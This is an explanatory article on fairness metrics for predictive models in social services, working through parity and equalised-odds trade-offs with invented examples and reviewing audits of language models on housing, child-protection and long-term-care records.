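The theorem does not carry over fully to outcomes with three or more levels, such as the housing scale that Lee and colleagues used. Suppose equalised odds holds in its strict form, so that people at the same recorded level have the same chance of each prediction in both groups. Let $p_j(a)$ be the share of group $a$ at level $j$. The parity gap at predicted level $k$ is then

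$$q_k(a) - q_k(b) = \sum_j \left[p_j(a) - p_j(b)\right] P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=j).$$

With two levels, this sum is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model is uninformative. With three, the differences in base rates can cancel out. In the following invented example, half of each group stays on the street, but more people in group A reach shelter and more in group B reach permanent housing. The model separates people who stay on the street from everyone else, but cannot distinguish those who reach shelter from those who reach permanent housing.

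| Recorded level | Share of A | Share of B | Predicted street | Predicted shelter | Predicted permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 50% | 50% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Shelter | 30% | 20% | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Permanent housing | 20% | 30% | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| **Selection rate in both groups** | | | **50%** | **30%** | **20%** |

Both metrics hold exactly, even though the base rates differ and the model is informative. It predicts "street" for 80% of the people who stay on the street and for 20% of the others. Both metrics can hold because the model's predictions give no information about the one distinction on which the groups differ.

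Grazioso and colleagues prove the general condition that the sum above must be zero at every predicted level. Equivalently, the vector of base-rate differences must lie in the null space of the confusion matrix. This means that the extra people group A has at some levels must, taken together, receive the same mix of predictions as the extra people group B has at others. The model can still give each level a different mix of predictions. Suppose group A has 10 percentage points more of its people at each of street and permanent housing, and group B has 20 more at shelter. Both metrics can hold if people who reach shelter receive a mix of predictions halfway between the mixes for the other two levels, for example 45% "street", 10% "shelter" and 45% "permanent".

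Grazioso and colleagues consider such a match extremely rare in practice. The differences in base rates come from the population, whereas the confusion matrix depends on the data, the type of model and the random numbers used in training, so nothing makes the two match. This argument is convincing for an exact match, but an approximate one seems more plausible, because a model that often confuses neighbouring levels would come close to the example in the table. An agency that finds small gaps on both metrics despite different base rates should therefore check whether its model can distinguish the levels at all.

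Lee and colleagues' metric compares only the true positive rate at each level, and it is much easier to combine with parity. With the same base rates as before, suppose a model is right for 70% of the people at every level in both groups. Whenever it is wrong about someone who reached shelter or permanent housing, it predicts "street". Among people who stayed on the street, it wrongly predicts shelter for 8% of group A and 22% of group B, and permanent housing for 22% of group A and 8% of group B. The selection rates are then 50%, 25% and 25% in both groups. All the true positive rate gaps and parity gaps are zero, and the groups are treated differently only in which wrong prediction people who stayed on the street receive. Similarly, at the bank's point C, the groups differed in their false positive rates.

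### What parity costs in accuracy

Statistical parity also limits how accurate a model can be when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a yes-or-no prediction satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap:

$$Err_a + Err_b \geq |p_a - p_b|.$$

Under statistical parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates, so at least one group's error rate is half that gap or more. This is because a group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. If 40% of one group have the outcome and the model selects 30%, it must miss at least 10% of the group. If 20% of another group have the outcome and the model also selects 30% of them, it must wrongly select at least 10%. Changing the shared selection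 rate reduces one of these minimum errors only by increasing the other, so their sum never falls below 20 points. When parity is only approximate, Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the sum is the base-rate gap minus the gap between selection rates.

The bound is easiest to see if the bank knows exactly who would repay but still selects the same share of each group. It could select a third of each, making no errors among the experienced workers and wrongly selecting 23.3% of the young, or about 467 people. Or it could select a tenth of each, making no errors among the young and turning down 1,400 experienced workers who would have repaid. Either way, the two groups' error rates add up to 23.3 percentage points, which equals the base-rate gap. A bank that wanted the fewest errors overall would choose the first option, where all the errors fall on the smaller group. Its overall error rate would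 be only 5.8%, which illustrates Zhao and Gordon's warning that this figure can look low while a minority's error rate is high.

Equalised odds imposes no such minimum, because a model that predicts every case correctly satisfies it whatever the base rates are, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows that numerical predictions satisfying parity must also have a large error in at least one group when the distributions of the true values differ enough. If one group spent an average of 60 nights in a shelter and another spent 100, predictions with the same average for both groups would be off by an average of at least 20 nights in at least one group.

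The bound barely constrains models that already make many errors. The invented agency's model is wrong about 22% of group A and 16% of group B. These error rates total 38 points, well above the 20 that exact parity would require. In a similar case, Zhao and Gordon predicted whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. An ordinary neural network had a parity gap of 18.9 points and an overall error rate of 15.7%. They then penalised the network whenever a second network could predict a person's gender from the first network's internal representation. One setting of the penalty reduced the parity gap to 3.2 points and raised the error rate only to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap by a further 0.4 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

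## How can a change to the model narrow one gap and widen the other?

The parity gap is the sum of the base-rate term, a part from the TPR gap and a part from the FPR gap, so a change that shrinks one part can enlarge another. The base-rate term is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the model's average TPR and its average FPR. Developers cannot alter the base rates, but almost any change to the model alters the difference between the average TPR and FPR.

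Suppose the invented agency, with base rates of 40% in group A and 20% in group B, replaces a weak model with a better one. It then sets a separate threshold for each group so that the better model selects the same share of both. In the table, a negative gap means that group B has the higher rate.

| | Weak model | Better model | Better model, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, A / B | 60% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 70% / 90% |
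| FPR, A / B | 40% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 5% / 16.25% |
| Selection rate, A / B | 48% / 42% | 38% / 24% | 31% / 31% |
| TPR gap | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| FPR gap | 0 | 0 | −11.25 |
| **Parity gap** | **6** | **14** | **0** |
| Base-rate term | 3 | 14 | 13.9 |
| Wrong predictions, of 300 | 122 | 40 | 45 |

### A more accurate model

The better model removes the TPR gap, but the parity gap grows from 6 points to 14. In the weak model, the base-rate term contributed 3 points to the parity gap (20 × 0.15) and the TPR gap contributed the other 3 (0.3 × 10). The upgrade removes the TPR contribution, but it also widens the difference between the average TPR and the average FPR from 15 points to 70, which raises the base-rate term to 14. The weak model wrongly predicted "housed" for 40% of the unhoused people in each group, and these 80 errors made the groups' selection rates more alike than their outcomes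 were. The better model avoids most of these errors, so its selection rates reflect more of the difference in outcomes, with group A getting housing twice as often.

If the model kept improving equally in both groups, its parity gap would approach 20 points, the difference between the groups' base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* proves that the parity gap cannot exceed this difference in any model that satisfies equalised odds. A model whose error rates differ between groups can have a larger gap. The agency's original model had a gap of 22 points, so making it perfect would narrow the gap by 2 points.

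Higher accuracy does not always close the error gaps either. Suppose the developers improve the weak model mainly for group A, perhaps because they have twice as many past cases from it. The TPR rises to 90% in group A but only to 60% in group B, and the FPR falls to 10% in both. This model makes 36 errors, fewer than the better model in the table, yet its TPR gap has widened to 30 points and its parity gap to 22. Lee and colleagues, whose data include far more men than women, offer a similar explanation for the wider gaps in their fine-tuned housing model.

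Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, express the relation between accuracy and the two metrics in one equation. It uses mutual information, written $I$, which is zero when knowing one variable tells nothing about another:

$$I(\hat{Y};A \mid Y) = I(\hat{Y};A) + I(Y;\hat{Y} \mid A) - I(Y;\hat{Y}).$$

The left side measures the departure from equalised odds, and the first term on the right measures the departure from statistical parity. The last term is the information the predictions give about the outcome, which Hertweck and Räz use to measure accuracy. This term is subtracted, so more accuracy brings a model closer to equalised odds, but only if the other two terms on the right do not rise by as much. Hertweck and Räz tested this with simple statistical models on three standard datasets, about credit, rearrest and income. Adding a reward for accuracy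 produced no stable improvement in equalised odds. This is weak evidence, because ordinary training already aims at accuracy and the extra reward changed little.

Their other result is more useful to an agency. When they penalised a model for departing from parity, it also moved closer to equalised odds, and the reverse held too. The impossibility theorem allows this. In the agency's original model, all three parts of the parity gap had the same sign, so closing both error gaps would also have roughly halved the parity gap. The metrics conflict only after that, when the base-rate term is the only part of the parity gap left.

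### Separate thresholds for each group

To close the better model's 14-point parity gap, the agency raises the threshold for group A and lowers it for group B. The model then selects 62 of the 200 people in group A and 31 of the 100 in group B, which is 31% of each group. The base-rate term barely changes because the model still separates the two outcomes about as well as before. Since the parity gap is now zero, the error gaps must cancel that term. The TPR gap contributes 0.3 × −20 = −6 points, and the FPR gap contributes 0.7 × −11.25 = −7.9 points.

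In group A, the model now correctly identifies 56 of the 80 people who get housing instead of 64, and its false positives fall from 12 to 6. In group B, it correctly identifies 18 of the 20 instead of 16, and its false positives rise from 8 to 13. The new thresholds favour group B if a positive prediction brings help, but harm it if the agency takes "housed" to mean that a person will manage alone.

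The scores have not changed. The agency's figures fit a model that offers both groups the same combinations of TPR and FPR, like the one Bargh and colleagues consider. An auditor who saw only the error rates might conclude that the model performs worse on group A's files, but the 20-point TPR gap comes entirely from the thresholds.

Imposing parity on the weak model would have produced much smaller error gaps. Lowering group B's threshold until its TPR was 56% and its FPR 46% would have raised its selection rate to 48%, the same as group A's. The error gaps would then have been 4 and 6 points, because the base-rate term to cancel was small. An agency that requires equal selection rates, and keeps that rule when it upgrades to a better model, may therefore see its error gaps widen.

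### One answer for nearly everyone

A model can also close both gaps by no longer distinguishing between people. If the agency's model predicted "not housed" for all 300 clients, it would have no gaps and would be wrong only about the 100 who get housing, whereas the weak model was wrong about 122. An agency that compared the two on accuracy and both fairness metrics would prefer the model that predicts "not housed" for everyone, even though it gives no information about which clients are likely to get housing.

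*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found this behaviour in three small language models, with one to two billion parameters, that were trained on general text but not to follow instructions. On records of criminal defendants, the models predicted the same class for everyone. On American census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, two of the models had exactly 50% accuracy without examples in the prompt, and all their gaps between Black and white people were 0.00. When the researchers added four examples chosen by a balanced method, accuracy rose to 66% and 65%, the parity gaps to 8 and 7 points, and the larger of the two error gaps to 12 and 11 points.

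The study attributes the new gaps to the examples. That may be right, but any examples that made the models informative could produce a parity gap if the groups' incomes differed. The error gaps are better evidence of a problem, since a difference in base rates does not by itself produce them.

Training can cause a similar collapse in quality. *TabTune* (2025) compares models built for tables of data rather than text. Full fine-tuning reduced one model's parity gap from 29 points to 5.5, but the accuracy of that model, TabICL, fell to 46%. Judging by the parity gap alone would still favour TabICL over TabDPT, which kept an accuracy of 86% under a lighter form of fine-tuning but had a parity gap of about 30 points.

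With several outcome levels, the collapse is often partial and harder to notice. If a model predicts "shelter" for at least 95% of each group, the groups' selection rates cannot differ by more than 5 points at any level. TPR gaps can be larger. If 20% of a group reach permanent housing and the model predicts something other than "shelter" for at most 5% of the group, it can identify up to a quarter of those who reach permanent housing, so the TPR gap at that level could be as large as 25 points. Lee and colleagues' untrained models tended to predict shelter. The least accurate of them, which was right for 23% of clients, had the smallest mean TPR deviation of any model they tested (0.012) but a maximum of 0.112. An agency can detect a collapse by checking the TPR at each level as well as the gaps, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer has a TPR close to 100% at that level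 and close to zero at most of the others.

### Fewer places

When an agency ranks people for places, the selection threshold rises as places become scarcer. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue that scarcity and accurate ranking together increase inequality between groups, measured by the ratio of their selection rates.

In their model, each person has a true level of need, $Z$, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Group $a$ has the higher mean, and $\Delta = \mu_a - \mu_b$ is the difference. The agency sees only a score, which mixes the true need with random noise $\varepsilon$:

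$$S = \rho Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

The ranking fidelity $\rho$ runs from 0, where the score is pure noise, to 1, where it equals the true need. Each group's scores then have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\rho\mu_a$ or $\rho\mu_b$. The agency selects everyone whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. Far out in the tail, the share of a normal distribution that lies beyond a distance $x$ from its mean is roughly proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}/x$. Dividing one group's share by the other's, and dropping a factor that approaches 1, gives

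$$\frac{P(S_a>t)}{P(S_b>t)} \approx \frac{e^{-(t-\rho\mu_a)^2/2}}{e^{-(t-\rho\mu_b)^2/2}} = e^{t\rho\Delta} \times e^{-\rho^2(\mu_a^2-\mu_b^2)/2}.$$

The terms in $t^2$ cancel and the last factor does not depend on the threshold, so the ratio of selection rates grows roughly as $\exp(t\rho\Delta)$, where $t$ is the threshold, $\rho$ the fidelity and $\Delta$ the gap between the groups. The ratio grows with the threshold because a normal curve falls proportionally faster further from its centre, so the same shift between two curves makes a larger proportional difference there.

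Moon and Guha's team checked the formula with a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups of equal size, with mean needs of 0.8 and 0.3, and then tested it on data from 583 families at the Children's Aid Society of Toronto. As in the team's earlier study, the language model Llama 3.1 classified each of the 37,201 case notes by whether it showed progress on the family's plan. A family's risk score was the share of its notes without progress. The mean score was 0.443 for the 178 families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for the 405 served by outer teams. The table uses the published selection rates at full fidelity, and the differences and ratios are calculated from these rates.

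| Share of people with a place | Simulation: rates | Difference | Ratio | Toronto: inner / outer | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82.9% / 67.1% | 15.8 | 1.2 | 78.3% / 73.5% | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| 45% | 54.8% / 35.2% | 19.6 | 1.6 | 49.7% / 42.9% | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 32.9% / 17.1% | 15.8 | 1.9 | 32.6% / 21.5% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 20.7% / 9.3% | 11.4 | 2.2 | 20.1% / 12.6% | 7.5 | 1.6 |
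| 5% | 7.4% / 2.6% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 9.1% / 3.2% | 5.9 | 2.8 |

As places fall from 25% to 5% in the Toronto data, the difference between the districts nearly halves, from 11.1 points to 5.9, while the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.8. An agency that reported only the difference would record an improvement and fall within the conventional tolerance of 10 points. Tests on differences become easy to pass when few people get places. If the invented agency had 15 places for its 300 clients and gave all 15 to group A, the parity gap would be only 7.5 points.

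The ratio between the groups' selection rates also depends on the model's fidelity. With the simulation's means and 5% of people selected, a fidelity of 0.5 would give selection rates of 6.3% and 3.7%, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Higher fidelity increases both the ratio and the difference between the rates, whereas cutting places increases the ratio but eventually shrinks the difference. The ratio grows exponentially with the threshold, but the threshold rises slowly as places are cut, so going from places for 5% of people to places for 1% would raise the simulated ratio only from 2.8 to 3.9.

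The Toronto test supports the claim about scarcity better than the claim about accuracy. Moon and colleagues did not have a more accurate model to compare, so they varied fidelity by adding random noise to the existing scores. Their results show that scrambling a ranking makes selection rates more alike, as enough noise always will, but not whether a model that read the case notes better would find a smaller or larger gap between the districts. The scores also had a standard deviation of only about 0.22. Unless the researchers rescaled them, noise with a standard deviation of 1, as in the theoretical model, would be twice as large as the signal even at a fidelity of 0.9.

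The groups were districts, used as a stand-in for social and economic differences, so the test did not directly measure gaps by race or gender. At 5%, the ratio is based on about 29 families, 16 of them from the inner city. If three of those 16 places had gone to outer families instead, the ratio would have been about 1.8. The language model's mistakes may also have contributed to the gap. In the earlier study, the model incorrectly reported progress more often in longer cases, so a district with longer cases could get lower risk scores for that reason alone.

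A second test used American records of 135,482 breast cancer patients and a conventional model that predicted their risk of dying within five years. Black patients had the higher average predicted risk. When the number of places fell from 25% of patients to 5%, the ratio of Black to white selection rates rose from 1.6 to 2.0, and the difference fell from 14.0 to 4.3 percentage points. With so many patients, these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The team also derived a version of the formula for heavily skewed scores, but it adds little independent support because it applies the same normal model to the logarithm of the score, and taking a logarithm does not change anyone's rank.

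How the ratio between two groups' chances changes as places become scarcer depends on how the agency ranks people. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses shelter figures from a large North American city to examine a rule that houses all families before any single adults. With places for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people would get housing. The difference is about one percentage point, but the claimants' chance is 26% higher. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults would halve that advantage, to 13%. Under the families-first rule, the ratio stopped rising once places were so scarce that only families received them, because further cuts reduced both groups' chances in the same proportion. With a few broad categories, then, the ratio need not keep growing as it does in the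 normal model.

Moon and colleagues prefer the ratio because differences are small for everyone under severe rationing, and because people compare their own chances with those of others. These are good reasons to report it, but a high ratio does not show that the ranking treats similar people differently. In their theoretical model, people with the same need have the same chance of a place whichever group they belong to, so the whole disparity comes from the difference in average need between groups. If that difference is real and the places help people, a ranking that sends more help to the needier group is working as intended. If it comes from biased records, or from past disadvantage that the agency does not want to reinforce, more accurate ranking makes the problem worse. The team suggests a lottery among everyone above a certain score, which reduces the ratio in either case but also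 passes over some people with higher scores.

The table shows which way each change moves the gaps when group A has the higher base rate or greater average need.

| Change | Difference in selection rates | Ratio of selection rates | TPR and FPR gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises until errors are equal in both groups | Usually widens, up to the base-rate gap | Usually widens | Close |
| Accuracy rises mainly for group A | Widens | Widens | TPR gap widens |
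| Separate thresholds equalise selection on an accurate model | Closes | Closes | Widen, with higher rates in group B |
| One answer for everyone | Closes | Equal, or undefined if the model selects nobody | Close |
| Fewer places, same ranking | Narrows once places are scarce | Widens under the normal model | Shrink towards zero as places run out |
| Less noise in the ranking, same number of places | Widens | Widens | No fixed direction |

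## What have audits on real case files found?

Agencies seldom open their case files to outsiders, so few audits exist. Lee and colleagues ran the most direct one, measuring both metrics on a language model's predictions from real records. Their data cover 471 people whom a street-outreach team saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The predicted outcome is the highest housing level, out of four, that each person had reached by 2021.

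### Housing outcomes after street outreach

Lee and colleagues tested two versions of Meta's Llama, with 17 and 70 billion parameters. They used both zero-shot and also fine-tuned the larger one. Some prompts included a summary of the client's case notes, and some included a cue that drew attention to the client's best placement before 2019. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a conventional model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the form fields alone. They compared men with women, and white, Black and other clients with one another.

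The table gives their results. The last four columns are deviations from the overall rate, not gaps between groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity, mean | Parity, maximum | TPR, mean | TPR, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17B zero-shot | 33.1% | 0.025 | 0.094 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| 17B zero-shot, cue | 61.5% | 0.029 | 0.093 | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| 17B zero-shot, summaries | 47.0% | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
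| 17B zero-shot, summaries and cue | 59.7% | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.155 |
| 70B zero-shot | 23.2% | 0.023 | 0.079 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| 70B zero-shot, summaries | 30.8% | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| 70B fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.027 | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| 70B fine-tuned, cue | 69.7% | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.157 |
| 70B fine-tuned, summaries | 68.6% | 0.025 | 0.081 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 70B fine-tuned, summaries and cue | 68.6% | 0.032 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.470 |
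| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.071 | 0.174 |

Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the size of the test set is unclear. They held back 15% of the clients for testing, which would be about 71 people. One more correct prediction would then raise accuracy by 1.4 points, but two of the fine-tuned versions differ by only half a point. So either the test covered more clients or the figures are averages over several runs.

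The mean parity deviation lies between 0.020 and 0.034 for all eleven models, although their accuracy runs from 23% to 70%. The mean TPR deviation varies sixfold. An agency that checked only the mean deviation in selection rates would have seen little difference between a model that was right about 23% of clients and one that was right about 70%. Lee and colleagues also give no base rates by group, so readers cannot tell how much of the parity deviation reflects the groups' different housing outcomes.

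Fine-tuning tripled the larger model's accuracy and raised its mean true positive rate (TPR) deviation from 0.012 to 0.071. Part of this rise probably occurred because fine-tuning corrected the model's tendency to predict shelter. But women had lower TPRs than men in most of the models, and the gap was largest after fine-tuning. Racial gaps were smaller. The random forest, which used no text, had the same mean TPR deviation as the fine-tuned model. This suggests that the gap comes from training on this agency's records, which include four men for every woman, rather than from anything peculiar to language models.

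The language models compare rather well with the random forest. The zero-shot 17B model with the cue was about as accurate (61.5% against 61.2%) and had smaller deviations on all four measures. This comparison is fairer than most in the audit because the similar accuracy rules out the possibility that one model has small gaps only because it is uninformative.

True positive rates count all wrong predictions equally, so they do not show a large difference between the models in how far off their errors were. Lee and colleagues also report the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average, over all clients, of the squared number of levels between prediction and outcome. It was 1.25 for the fine-tuned model and 1.14 for the untrained one, even though the fine-tuned model was right three times as often. Dividing each model's mean squared error by its share of wrong predictions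 gives an average squared error per wrong prediction of 5.3 for the fine-tuned model and 1.7 for the untrained one. Because a wrong prediction can only be off by one, two or three levels (1, 4 or 9 when squared), more than half of the fine-tuned model's errors must be two or three levels off, compared with less than a quarter of the untrained model's. One such error would be predicting "street" for someone who reached permanent housing. Lee and colleagues do not say which groups these larger errors affected.

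### Summaries and the cue

On the fine-tuned model, adding case-note summaries lowered all four deviations across the two metrics and reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points. The maximum parity deviation fell from 0.110 to 0.081, and the maximum TPR deviation fell from 0.209 to 0.097. Lee and colleagues base their main recommendation, to combine fine-tuning with summaries, on this result.

When the researchers added the cue to that version, the metrics again moved together, but this time all four deviations rose. Accuracy stayed at 68.6%, while the maximum TPR deviation rose nearly fivefold, from 0.097 to 0.470. This means that at one housing level, one group's true positive rate was 47 percentage points from the overall rate, and the gap between two of the groups was at least that large.

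Without summaries, the same cue mostly helped. It lowered the fine-tuned model's mean parity deviation and both TPR deviations, and raised the maximum parity deviation by only 0.004. Across the four fine-tuned rows, summaries lowered every deviation when the cue was absent and raised every deviation when it was present, which complicates the recommendation. An agency could lose the benefit of summaries by adding one line elsewhere in the prompt, and it would not see the loss in its accuracy figure.

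Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had balanced the model's use of the features and that the cue upset this balance. They also point out that past placements may reflect unequal access to housing. Neither idea explains why the cue does harm only alongside summaries. A jump confined to one group at one level may also depend on very few people.

Using summaries with the zero-shot 17B model raised its accuracy from 33.1% to 47.0% and lowered the maximum parity deviation from 0.094 to 0.074, but raised the maximum true positive rate (TPR) deviation from 0.088 to 0.125. Whether the change looked fairer therefore depended on whether an audit compared selection rates or true positive rates. Adding the cue to the summaries lowered the mean TPR deviation but raised the mean parity deviation from 0.026 to 0.030 and the maximum parity deviation from 0.074 to 0.108.

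Lee and colleagues then added up to ten more features to this last prompt, in order of importance. The mean TPR deviation was between 0.036 and 0.051, always higher than with the cue alone. The maximum parity deviation ranged from 0.076 to 0.112, so some of these prompts were better than the cue alone on parity but worse on TPR.

Lee and colleagues' commentary doesn't always match their tables, which are more reliable. They write that the zero-shot 17B model with summaries had a lower mean TPR deviation than the 70B model with summaries, but the figures are 0.044 for the 17B model and 0.039 for the 70B model. The 17B model was more accurate and had smaller parity deviations, but both of its TPR deviations were larger. They also say that the 70B model overtook the 17B model after fine-tuning, but they report no fine-tuned 17B model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from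 the effect of training.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that the case notes did not appear to add bias beyond what was already in the form fields, though they limit this conclusion to notes like theirs, which were short and heavily redacted. However, summaries raised the mean TPR deviation of both zero-shot models, from 0.028 to 0.044 in one and from 0.012 to 0.039 in the other. Both models also became more accurate, so the deviations may have grown because the models began to distinguish between clients. The audit can't rule out either this explanation or bias in the text.

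### Child-protection notes and an older method

An earlier child protection study had a much larger test set and a yes-or-no outcome, which makes the two metrics easier to follow. In *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) worked with an American county that uses a statistical tool to screen reports of maltreatment. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will remove them from home within two years.

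Field and colleagues rebuilt the tool as a random forest using 818 form fields, then made a second version that also counted 1,000 informative words in caseworkers' notes from the previous year. Counting words is a much older technique than using a large language model. They also tried a classifier based on RoBERTa, an early language model, but the random forest predicted better. Each version flagged the 25% of cases with the highest scores, matching the county's threshold for mandatory investigation. Of the 14,417 test cases, 4,133 had notes, since many families had no recent history with the agency.

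The table shows the rate for Black children minus the rate for white children, in percentage points.

| Cases | Rate | Fields only | Fields and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14,417 | Flagged | 3.18 | 2.73 |
| | False positive rate | 1.09 | 0.35 |
| | False negative rate | −2.87 | −4.00 |
| 4,133 with notes | False positive rate | 2.72 | 6.17 |
| | False negative rate | −0.92 | −4.44 |

Across all cases, the notes narrowed the parity gap and the FPR gap but widened the gap in false negatives. The minus sign on the false-negative gap means that, among children whom the county later removed, the model missed a smaller share of Black children than of white children. Black children's TPR was 2.87 points higher than white children's without the notes and 4.00 points higher with them. Field and colleagues describe this as better performance for Black children, which it is if an investigation protects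 a child, but it also means that more Black families are investigated.

The published rates are enough to split the parity gap into its three parts. With 25% of cases flagged, an overall TPR of 56.0% and an overall FPR of 19.6%, the base rate must be about 14.8%. The rest of the calculation is approximate because it uses overall rates instead of the average of the two groups' rates.

| Part of the parity gap | Fields only | Fields and notes |
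|---|---|---|
| FPR gap | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| TPR gap | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Base-rate term | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| **Parity gap** | **3.18** | **2.73** |

The county did not remove about 85% of the children, so the FPR gap has 85% of the weight and its fall outweighs the rise in the TPR gap. The base-rate term barely changes. In both columns, it implies that the removal rate was about 5 points higher for Black children than for white children. The columns should agree on this, because base rates do not depend on the model. Because of this term, closing both error gaps would still have left a parity gap of about 1.8 points.

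Among cases with notes, however, the FPR gap more than doubled, from 2.72 to 6.17 points, and the gap in false negatives grew from 0.92 to 4.44, so the model moved away from equalised odds on both measures. The second version treated the mere presence of notes as a sign of risk. It flagged 40.3% of the children with notes who stayed at home, up from 31.8%, and 70.2% of those the county removed, up from 59.5%. That added between 350 and 440 flags, and because the total was fixed at 25%, children without notes had to receive that many fewer.

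This shift explains how the FPR gap could narrow overall but widen among children with notes. If similar shares of Black and white children had notes, wrongful flags on children without notes must have fallen more for Black children than for white children. Field and colleagues report no evidence that notes increase unfairness in the aggregate. That is correct for the whole test set, but a family with a history at the agency would have reason to care more about the second half of the table. The researchers also warn that such a model could encourage repeated investigation of families already known to the agency.

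Field and colleagues retrained each model on 100 resampled versions of the training data, and the standard errors of these gaps were at most 0.22 points. Those errors reflect variation in the training data but not in which cases were chosen for the test set. The researchers also checked calibration and found that, among children in the highest score band, the county later removed a larger share of Black children than of white children. Adding notes did not appear to make this mismatch worse.

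### Disparities that arise before the prediction

Disparities can enter at any of the several steps before a model makes a prediction from case notes, including the writing of the notes. Field and colleagues compared the wording of 3.1 million notes and found that caseworkers used "whooped" more in notes about Black families, where other notes used "spanked". Caseworkers often quote the people they interview, directly or indirectly, so the notes reflect the families' speech as well as the caseworkers' own habits. Notes about white families discussed drug use more, while notes about Black families discussed punishment and basic needs such as housing more. A model can infer a family's race from such words even when race is not given as an input.

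Software that finds names in text also performed differently for Black and white clients. Field and colleagues took clients' names from the county's records, located them in the notes and measured the share that each program recognised. This share is a true positive rate, so comparing it between groups tests equal opportunity. In case notes, the widely used program SpaCy recognised 72.8% of white clients' first names and 61.5% of Black clients'. The best of the four programs recognised 98.0% and 96.2%, respectively. The programs tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words.

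A caseworker who used such a program to search a long file for relatives who could take in a child would overlook more relatives if the child were Black. The same weakness can affect a risk model, because agencies and researchers mask names to protect privacy, and a program that recognises fewer Black names leaves more of them in the text. Field and colleagues used SpaCy for part of their masking, although they removed the names of listed clients separately.

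Audits of summaries are more recent, and they matter most for language models. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) gives the full results behind LSE's announcement. The notes were assessments of older people's needs, each 200 to 500 words long, written by social workers in one London borough. Rickman had four models summarise the male and female versions of each text at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

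Google's Gemma used slightly more health terms overall in its summaries for men than for women, but the differences were larger for particular words. The male versions contained 15,065 terms for physical health and the female versions 14,391, a difference of just under 5%. For mental health, the difference was 8%. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 and 105 times, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". In another, the man's summary mentioned a complex medical history, while the woman's described her as living in a town house.

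Some of this may come from how Gemma worded its summaries. It often opened a woman's summary by describing the document, with a phrase such as "The text describes", and a man's summary by describing him. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in the female summaries and 2,726 times in the male ones. In a summary limited to 50 or 75 tokens, such an opening probably takes up room that a diagnosis could have filled. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any model added a condition that was not in the notes, so the problem with Gemma's summaries of women was mostly omission.

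Two older models, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, sometimes included different facts in their summaries for men and women. BART ended one woman's summary with a remark about her unwise decisions on care and left it out of the man's. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference. Llama 3 had also produced the male and female versions of the notes, but it reproduced the originals almost exactly, so this probably did not favour it much.

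Rickman's method can show whether a gender difference comes from the model, which neither fairness metric can do. Every person appears once as a man and once as a woman, so base rates are the same by design and any consistent difference comes from the model. But the swapped texts have no recorded outcomes, so they cannot be used to calculate a TPR or FPR. Running a predictive model on both versions of a file would connect the two approaches. Lee and colleagues came closest to this when they removed protected attributes from their prompts, which did not consistently improve accuracy or fairness. The summaries had already been written by then, and the team did not test whether changing the client's gender would have changed them.

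### Rankings without stable groups to compare

Both metrics assume that a model gives roughly the same answer about the same person each time. When Pokharel and colleagues had models rank the same homeless households twice, the two rankings did not agree closely. For the 325 single adults, the correlation between a model's two rankings was 0.48 with DeepSeek's model and 0.25 with Llama 3. For the 698 families it was 0.28 and 0.13, and for the 561 young people it was 0.03 and 0.20.

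A correlation of 0.13 means the two lists rank families almost independently. If the scores behind them are roughly normally distributed, only about 10 of the 70 families in the top tenth of the first list would also be in the top tenth of the second, compared with 7 if the lists were random. A gap between groups that an auditor measured on one list might therefore be absent from the next.

Pokharel and colleagues did not compare protected groups, and a comparison could easily have looked reassuring, because a random list tends to satisfy both statistical parity and equalised odds. An agency therefore needs to test for stability before comparing groups, which only requires running the model a second time and needs no outcome data.

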